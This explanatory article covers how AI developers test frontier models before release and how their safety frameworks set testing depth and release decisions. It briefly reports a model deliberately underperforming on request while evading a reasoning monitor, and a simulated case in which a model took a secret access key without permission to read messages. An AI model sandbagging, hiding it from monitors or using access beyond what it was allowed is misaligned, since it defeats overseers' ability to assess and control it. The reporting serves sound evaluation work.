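# How Safety Testing of AI Models Scales with Capability: Cyber, CBRN and Jailbreak Tests and Release Decisions

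## What is tested before a general-purpose model is released

A general-purpose AI model writes, programs and reasons about science for anyone who sends it a request. The knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher or a network administrator can also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Developers therefore test before release how much a model could help someone cause harm, and how well its safeguards hold up against people who try to bypass them.

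Developers publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and also gives the reasons for releasing it. Two cards from early September 2026 show the practice in its mature form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages and covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company placed at the highest level of its scale for hacking ability.

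### The order of work

Both companies follow a similar sequence. Testers measure what the model can do with its protections off. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability it defined in advance, at which its own rules call for stronger protections. Testers then attack the protections, and the developer decides who gets the model and on what terms.

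In practice, the steps overlap. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. OpenAI required Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before the company's own staff could use it, well ahead of any public launch.

Test results seldom show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. A threshold describes an effect in the world, for example that the model would significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to produce a weapon, and no test score measures that directly. Developers therefore use indicative thresholds, which are scores on single tests that count as evidence but not as proof. Astra exceeded three of the four that OpenAI uses for help to novices in biology, and the company treated the model as having crossed the actual threshold as a precaution. Anthropic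 says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 passes the corresponding threshold, and it too applies the protections anyway. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August 2026 while Astra was still in preparation, follows the same reasoning. After a few days of test results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability. Both companies thus respond to doubt with more protection. This makes the model's exact position less important, and Anthropic says that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place.

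Those protections, or safeguards, come in several layers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests or answers and can block them. The other layers are account checks, monitoring and security for the model's weights (its trained parameters). Testers check whether the safeguards catch the requests they should, and then whether they still do so under deliberate attack. For Fable 5.1, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking the safeguards, using more than 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, the contractor obtained no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a bypass that works across many different harmful requests.

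A developer can release the same weights to different users on different terms. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with classifiers that block much work in biology and computer security. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the classifiers flag. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, an arrangement the industry calls trusted access. For Astra, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI had already announced that it would open advanced cybersecurity work first to a group of testers and then to trusted-access users. Outside organisations supply evidence at several points in this process, but Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, and each company writes the thresholds for the models it sells and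 judges the results.

### Measuring ability without the refusals

A model may score low on a test of dangerous knowledge because it does not know the answers or because it refuses to give them. The difference matters for risk assessment because a jailbreak may later remove the refusal and leave the knowledge intact. Testers can switch off a safety classifier, but refusal training is harder to remove because it changes the model's own parameters. Developers therefore prepare a "helpful-only" version of the model, without refusal training, which they reserve for testing underlying ability.

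Testers who use the ordinary model instead have to correct for refusals, and the method of correction can decide the outcome. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and an indicative threshold of 80%, the score of a consensus of experts. Astra answered 38 questions correctly and scored 63.33%, well below the threshold. To get an upper estimate, OpenAI then counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct. This raised the score to 54 out of 60, or 90%, which implies that the model declined 16 questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refused questions out of the count in its own tests. That method would give Astra 38 out of 44 on OpenAI's test, or about 86%, which is also above the threshold.

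Testing a helpful-only model can also understate what the finished model can do. Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also suspects that some of the scientific weaknesses its experts noted were worse in that version than in the finished model, which modestly lowered its confidence in the assessment. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI's helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating the model.

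Tests of even a flawless helpful-only model would show only part of what it can do. Testers use tools, prompting and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model is capable of, a process called elicitation, but they could always have tried harder. In a small experiment in Anthropic's card, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 out of 16 stages towards a full attack on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. When the test program prompted the model to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. An attacker with months to spare can put much more effort into elicitation than that. OpenAI accordingly calls its results a "lower bound" and says that other prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might raise them.

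Outside testers work under even tighter limits. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had access to Astra for three days.

A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately gotten wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether Astra would sandbag without being asked, but it shows that Astra can, which makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability.

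Scores can also overstate a model's capability. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated the result. It is therefore fair to call a score a "lower bound" in the sense that testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, but a high score on old, public material may partly reflect memory.

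### The standard categories

The two September cards differ in headings and order, but they cover the same ground.

| Category | What testers measure | A result from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Help with known weapons; ability to stand in for rare experts on new ones | Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 on a 0–4 scale of added help |
| Cyber-offence | Finding software flaws and building exploits, which are working methods of using them to take control | Mythos 5.1 built full exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs |
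| Automation of AI research | Ability to do the work of the developer's own researchers | Astra scored 78.05% on 41 real bugs from past OpenAI experiments |
| Harmful requests | Harmful prompts handled safely; harmless prompts wrongly refused | Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and 0% without a system prompt |
| Jailbreaks | Resistance to users who try to get past the safeguards | Four outside firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria |
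| Misuse of agents | Refusal when a user sets the model to harmful work with software tools | Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent |
| Prompt injection | Resistance to instructions hidden in material that the model reads | Attackers succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases within 15 attempts; against its predecessor, 27.0% |
| The model's own conduct | Deception, overstepping of permissions, evasion of oversight | Monitors flagged 34 serious cases in 54,218 simulated coding tasks; for the predecessor, 73 |

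Several of these categories look similar but differ in where the harmful intention comes from. With harmful requests, jailbreaks and the misuse of agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox), it comes from the user. In a prompt injection, it comes from a third party, who hides an instruction in an email or web page. An agent reads the text and may obey it. Tests of the model's own conduct don't need a person with harmful intentions. In one of OpenAI's simulated cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and without asking, the model took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages.

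For jailbreaks and injections, the number of attempts matters as much as the quality of each, so a resistance rate means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of them would pass a series of 15 about 86% of the time and a series of 100 only about 37% of the time.

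Discussions of AI and weapons usually refer to CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards name their category after biology and chemistry alone, and neither reports a capability test for nuclear or radiological weapons. Chemistry also gets less testing than biology. All the automated weapons tests in Anthropic's card concern biology, and its evidence on chemistry comes from expert reviewers. OpenAI puts biology tests first and uses them as the indicator for the whole category, on the grounds that biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones. That is a reasonable way to prioritize, but it assumes that a model's skill in the two fields rises together. It also doesn't explain why neither card reports nuclear or radiological tests.

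### Four kinds of test

Tests within a category differ in depth, and deeper tests cost more. Automated question sets are the cheapest. The model answers dozens or hundreds of questions, a program marks the answers, and the developer can repeat the test on every snapshot of the model. Developers can easily compare the scores with those of human specialists who answered the same questions. These tests measure the model's knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need in a laboratory or an attack.

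In an agent task, the model gets tools, a working environment and hours of time, and is scored on what it achieves. ExploitGym, an academic test that both developers use, contains 869 real software flaws. To pass a task, the model must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by taking control of the target, and a second check must confirm that it used the intended flaw. Such tasks are closer to real work and harder to pass by guessing. They use far more computing power, and they need secure isolation because a model that can pass them may also be able to escape the test environment.

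In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to elicit the most harmful output they can from the model. They can follow up on a promising answer and notice errors that no marking scheme anticipated. Their scores depend heavily on who gives them. Two of the chemistry experts who examined Mythos 5.1 rated its help as equal to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0, meaning it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. With panels this small, the experts' written observations are more informative than the median score.

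The most expensive method is the uplift trial, which directly measures how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means. Testers recruit participants, give the model to some of them, and compare their results with those of the rest. Trials in a working laboratory take the longest. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for a model that does not push the frontier, because it considers them unlikely to change the assessment. For Astra, OpenAI drew on earlier laboratory studies, and it acknowledges that further studies might change its conclusion about biology.

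Some exercises fall in between, such as one Anthropic reports in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours and access to the model to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists. Graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists, which suggests that the model makes up for much of the difference in expertise. But because every team had the model, the exercise cannot show how much it helped. Seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without it, an opinion that a trial with a comparison group would have tested.

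### Saturation

Another weakness of cheap tests is that they become saturated as models improve, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic's test of exploits for the Firefox 147 browser is nearly saturated. In 250 attempts each, Claude Opus 5 produced 131 working exploits (52.4%), Claude Mythos 5 produced 221 (88.4%) and Mythos 5.1 produced 245 (98.0%). The next model can produce at most five more, however much more capable it is.

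A saturated test still shows that a model has at least the ability in question, but it can no longer help the developer rule anything out, which is the use that matters near a threshold. Anthropic had this problem with its test of online influence campaigns, in which a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 had to run a deceptive operation on a simulated social network. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios, within the range that the company associates with its upper threshold for manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive, because the test was near its ceiling and the people being persuaded were also simulated. Both objections are sound, but they left Anthropic with a result that pointed to danger and no test good enough to confirm or dismiss it.

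Developers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one. OpenAI dropped two older hacking tests as saturated, and when Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's version of ExploitBench at the lowest effort setting tried, the company also relied on a new set of flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. In biology, it introduced three tests built on unpublished laboratory data. Producing new material like this takes money and expert time, and scores on a new test can't be compared directly with earlier models' scores on the old one. The developer must also decide what score on the new test should cause alarm. For the three new biology tests, OpenAI set preliminary thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

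The other remedy is to rely on slower kinds of evidence. Anthropic now describes its automated biology tests as necessary but not sufficient for models of this class, and also gives weight to red-teamers' reports. It did not run its automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1 at all, because recent Claude models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. Instead, it based its judgement mainly on how the model performed in its researchers' daily work. As models improve, less of the verdict rests on tests that someone outside the company could rerun.

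### A worked example: harmful requests

One of the simplest tests uses harmful requests, and it shows why a safety score alone can mislead. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Some were clearly harmful, while others touched on the same sensitive subjects but deserved an answer. The company ran both sets on the model alone and on the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) adds safety guidance. The additional classifiers were off in both runs.

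| Model and setting | Harmful prompts handled harmlessly | Benign prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to about 53 in every 1,000 harmful prompts and refused no benign prompts. With the claude.ai system prompt, it gave a harmful response to about 5 in every 1,000 harmful prompts and refused 3 or 4 in every 1,000 benign ones.

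A useless model could get a perfect score on either column alone. A program that refused everything would score 100% on harmful prompts, and one that answered everything would never refuse a benign one. Using both columns also affects how models compare. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 5 on harmful prompts and slightly better on benign ones, so which is preferable depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 does better on both.

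How much each type of error matters depends on how common each type of request is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a million requests on sensitive subjects are harmful. Without the system prompt, the model would give about 533 harmful responses and wrongly refuse no requests. With the system prompt, it would give about 47 harmful responses and wrongly refuse some 3,400 requests, or about seven for each harmful response prevented. That may well be justified when the harm is grave, but not when it is slight.

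Anthropic attributes most of the model's shortfall against Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, often while discouraging use. Anthropic's graders counted these answers as failures to catch as many kinds of error as possible. Because the 5.33% rate comes from strict grading on hard prompts, it is little indication of how often ordinary users receive something dangerous.

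Developers face the same tradeoff whenever they tighten a safeguard. SecureBio compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on biology requests, with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra also wrongly refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%.

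## How company frameworks decide how deeply a model is tested

A developer cannot run its slowest tests on every model it releases, so it needs a rule for deciding which models to test fully. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each written such rules into a framework that links the depth of testing, and the protections that follow, to what a model can do.

The three documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in version 2; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1 since 17 April, which applies to Google DeepMind's models. The companies can change these rules themselves. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties in May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

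| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with defined levels | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Levels | One threshold per threat (two for weapons) | High and Critical | Critical, plus a lower "tracked" level in two areas |
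| Main trigger | Release of a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed; a report on all models every 3–6 months | Any frontier model meant for release | First outside release of a new frontier model |
| Safety margin | No fixed distance; doubtful cases count as crossed | Indicative thresholds and strong elicitation | Alert thresholds ahead of the critical level |
| Who recommends | In-house specialists | Safety Advisory Group | No named body |
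| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An "appropriate governance function" |

### Anthropic: from fixed intervals to judgement

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, required a full round of tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power, so a company that uses three times the computing power three times as efficiently has increased its effective compute ninefold.

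The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that tests had to trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still only a sixth of what the dangerous level would take. A model just below the warning point could grow fourfold before its next test, which would bring it to about two-thirds of the compute for the dangerous level, so that test would still catch it in time. With a buffer smaller than fourfold, a model could have passed one test and reached the dangerous level before the next.

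In practice, Anthropic could not measure the buffer. After the policy's first year, it reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the factor of six, and that its techniques could not predict such distances with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. Version 2.0, of October 2024, dropped the fixed buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. It required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one, which Anthropic defined as fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after the initial training.

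Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed those numbers too. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each release. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and its riskiest internal ones. Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It has 30 days to produce the same kind of analysis when an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

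Much now depends on Anthropic's judgment of whether one model "significantly" exceeds another. The company could tell that it had missed a deadline by three days, but nobody can show with similar precision that it got this judgment wrong. Its trouble with the buffer suggests that the old numbers were less informative than they looked, though they did leave the company less discretion.

None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Of the other two, one covers sabotage by AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and one covers automated research. Anthropic reports hacking tests in its system cards, and in April 2026 it withheld a model from general release because of its hacking ability, but the policy doesn't specify a level of hacking ability that requires stronger protections.

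Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They must report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board. At least 200 employees see an unredacted copy of the report. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the trust asks for one. It must also arrange one if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information an outside researcher would need to judge it.

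### The commitment to pause

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed in its 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic says that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one company paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't.

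The change drew public criticism in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

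The dispute is largely about what other developers would do if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Its remaining commitment covers only the easier cases, and only models past the threshold for automated research. Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. It has made no promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would set it back most, though it says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

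A bad test result used to have a consequence fixed in advance. Now it feeds into an argument about risks and benefits that the company's own executives judge. If that argument relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. This requirement is a useful check on that kind of reasoning, but no test result triggers it.

### OpenAI: automated tests as the gate

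OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 partly because it had begun to release models more often. It wanted automated tests that could keep up with the releases, and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests were still accurate. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any AI agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially extends what such systems can do. A major change in the terms of an existing release, such as publishing a model's weights, can also trigger a new assessment.

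OpenAI runs the automated tests on each of these models and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which gathers more evidence through slower methods such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If a model stays below every indicative threshold, the group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and ask for no further testing.

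The results of the less resource-intensive tests thus determine whether anyone runs the more intensive ones. The safety margin depends on where OpenAI sets the indicative thresholds and how hard it tries to get a high score from the model. OpenAI commits to testing at the strongest settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If it plans to publish the weights, it should also train the model further, as an attacker could. Where a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI should find a way around this or use a cautious upper estimate of its capability. But OpenAI does not say how far an indicative threshold is from the real one, so outsiders cannot tell how large the safety margin is.

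The framework also helps explain why Astra's card reports no capability test for nuclear or radiological weapons. To qualify for a High or Critical level, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what older tools allow, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list of research topics. It reasoned that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse requests for help with these weapons.

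A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. When OpenAI wrote version 2 of the framework, it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. It therefore did not specify the safeguards for that level, and said it would halt further development until it had done so.

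By August 2026, Astra was close enough for this rule to matter. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped for two weeks all reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, continued some work on Astra under stricter security, and promised to revise the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI specifies the protections that would end a halt, so the rule lets the company decide how long any halt lasts.

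OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decisions and may do so without the group. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, so the strongest check lies with people further from the testing. The status of the team that assesses these risks is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

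### Google: a full assessment, then checks for change

Google carries out a "critical capability assessment" before the first outside release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another one only if it shows meaningful new abilities or a material rise in performance, and Google also believes that the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risks. To decide, Google compares the later version with the last one that went through a full assessment. It looks at characteristics such as the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and it may run lighter versions of its danger tests.

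Under the second condition, the outcome depends on why Google accepted the earlier model's risks. If it accepted them because that model was too weak to help an attacker much, a large gain in ability would undermine that reason. If it relied on strong safeguards, its reason might still hold after the same gain, and Google could release a much more capable model without a new full assessment.

Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections could add to severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for two less extreme dangers: significant but not severe harm from CBRN weapons, and models able to get around basic oversight. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new levels should help the company spot such risks sooner.

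Google also has the most explicit safety margin of the three companies. For each critical level it sets an alert threshold, which a model should trigger if it might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. Anthropic's factor of six was a numerical margin based on the same logic. When a model triggers the alert, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually adds protections. If Google judges the risks acceptable and the critical level still distant, though, it may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also means that a company under pressure to release a model can move a threshold the model has just reached.

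Google gives little detail about who makes these decisions. An "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before a release, but the governance section is a single paragraph that names no office or person. One outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the tracked levels an improvement but the governance section "thin", and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

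Google's first major release under these rules in autumn 2026 was Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model. On 30 September, Google withheld the model from the general public and limited who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on 13 October.

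Google assessed Argon against critical levels in every domain of the framework, and against the tracked levels for CBRN weapons and loss of control. Outside organisations tested it independently in all three areas of misuse (CBRN weapons, hacking and manipulation). Google also considered whether the model recognised CBRN tests as tests or deliberately underperformed on them. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had begun to automate some parts of it with humans still involved.

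A restricted release can require less testing under the framework. Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, and it considers the size of the audience when judging the remaining risk. Argon still went through the full set of assessments.

### Claude Opus 5: testing by comparison

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July 2026, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release. It based much of its risk assessment on comparisons with Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considers uplift trials optional for this kind of model.

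| Area | What Anthropic ran on Opus 5 | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Automated tests for help with known weapons and with new ones | Level with Mythos 5 or slightly ahead on these tests; weaker once other evidence counts |
| Hacking | Five tests, two of them new to its cards, plus trials by the UK AI Security Institute | Ahead of Opus 4.8, behind Mythos 5 |
| AI research | Set tasks, internal measures of acceleration, a general capability index | Comparable to Mythos 5 |
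| Conduct | Behavioural audit, monitoring of internal use, outside testing | No new concerns; risk "very low", as for Fable 5 |

The reduction was narrower than "lighter testing" suggests. The card runs to more than 190 pages, and Anthropic had both its own staff and outsiders test the safeguards against deliberate attack. But both sets of biology results come from automated tests, and the card has no section on slower work such as an uplift trial or expert red-teaming. Anthropic brought in expert reviewers again for Mythos 5.1 in September.

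The biology comparison is also the least reliable. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better, so Anthropic could not have called it the weaker model based on those tests alone. Anthropic used additional evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still stronger, and therefore that Opus 5 fell short of the threshold for help with new weapons. An expert red-teaming exercise on Opus 5 would have tested that conclusion more directly.

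The evidence for the ranking is much better in hacking. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 built more working exploits than Opus 5 by a margin too wide to be noise. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that it let all Opus 5 users search source code for flaws, which helps defenders. It still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers use more often.

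In this card, Anthropic based two decisions about Opus 5 on comparisons with other models. It applied the protections for known weapons because it judged Opus 5 broadly more capable than older models that it already treated as dangerous. An error there would cause some needless refusals. For new weapons, it left the higher classification off because it judged Opus 5 weaker than a model already assessed. This second comparison is riskier because a wrong ranking could leave a dangerous ability unrecognised.

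OpenAI covers two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to Astra's card. It has a stricter rule for exempting a model based on the model it came from. When OpenAI distils a model (trains a new one to imitate it), fine-tunes it or compresses it, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, but only if the original was below the High level and nothing suggests a significant rise in ability. A model derived from Astra would not qualify, though it might still avoid a separate assessment if Astra's safeguards report already covered its risks. The weaker model would then have the stronger model's protections, which is safer than relying on a weaker model's assessment to clear a stronger one.

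### Where "no more capable" fails

Models with similar overall ability can differ widely in a dangerous domain. Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability and ahead on some, yet far behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. A new model could as easily be far ahead. Suppose it scores ten points lower than an old model on nine abilities and thirty points higher on the tenth. Its average is six points lower, so it is no more capable overall, but if the tenth ability is virology, the old model's assessment doesn't cover the new one. For that assessment to apply, the new model must be no more capable in each dangerous domain, on a test that neither model has saturated.

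Small increases between releases can also add up to a large one. If each new model has 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before, each increase is small, but after six releases the total growth is 4.8-fold, more than Anthropic's old trigger for a full assessment. Google's rule guards against this by comparing each new model with the last version that went through a full assessment. Anthropic compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has analysed publicly, but one of those analyses may itself have relied on a comparison, as the Opus 5 analysis did in part.

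Any error in the original assessment carries over to models cleared by comparison with it. If testers underestimated Mythos 5's abilities in biology, they would have underestimated Opus 5's too. Even a sound assessment goes out of date, because people keep finding better prompts and building better supporting software. These can make both models more capable, so both could move closer to a threshold even if the new model remained no more capable than the old one.

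Some risks don't depend on capability. A cheaper model of equal ability gives an attacker more attempts for the same money. Equally capable models may also behave differently. Anthropic gave Opus 5 its own behavior assessment, about 40 pages long, and found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Comparing its scores with Fable 5's would not have revealed this. Safeguards also need testing on each model, because two equally capable models may be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

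The companies apply similar reasoning to models they did not build. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker protections, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's unprotected release, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. This reasoning may be correct for a single release, but if every developer uses it, each release lowers the standard for the next, and no one decides whether the total risk is acceptable. OpenAI's conditions only partly solve this problem, because a company that must stay stricter than its least careful rival can still relax its safeguards a great deal.

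### The search for a single measure

These comparisons would be easier with a common scale of general ability. Without one, developers sometimes define a level of capability by naming a model. For example, OpenAI's August 2026 rules require closer monitoring of reinforcement learning and of tests with tools for any model "of Sol capability or higher".

Anthropic needs a scale most for its threshold on automated research. It would count the threshold as crossed if either models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research, and seemed likely to keep rising. A doubled pace means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if effective compute ordinarily grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). The July 2026 revision added that a steady or slowing pace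 would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that there may then be good grounds to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. It admits that this threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

Anthropic tracks the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The index gives each AI model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is then 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a steepness of 1, a model whose ability is two points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one four points above it 98%. The first two-point gain adds 38 percentage points and the second only 10. A harder benchmark would show the second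 gain more clearly. Because the index puts all benchmarks on one scale, Anthropic can use it to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

Such an index is reasonable for measuring whether progress is speeding up, but poor for clearing a particular model. Because it averages over abilities, it can miss a gain in a single ability, as can the test of whether a model is "no more capable overall". It also depends on which benchmarks it includes, and Anthropic chooses those for its own version.

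OpenAI put forward a different yardstick on 30 November 2026. As The Next Web reported, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The measure they suggested, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text:

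perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

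Calculating perplexity doesn't require a set of exam questions, and the measure can keep falling long after models have mastered the usual benchmarks. A developer can also calculate it before turning a newly trained model into a product. Like the trigger in Anthropic's first policy, the proposal follows the growth of the underlying model.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

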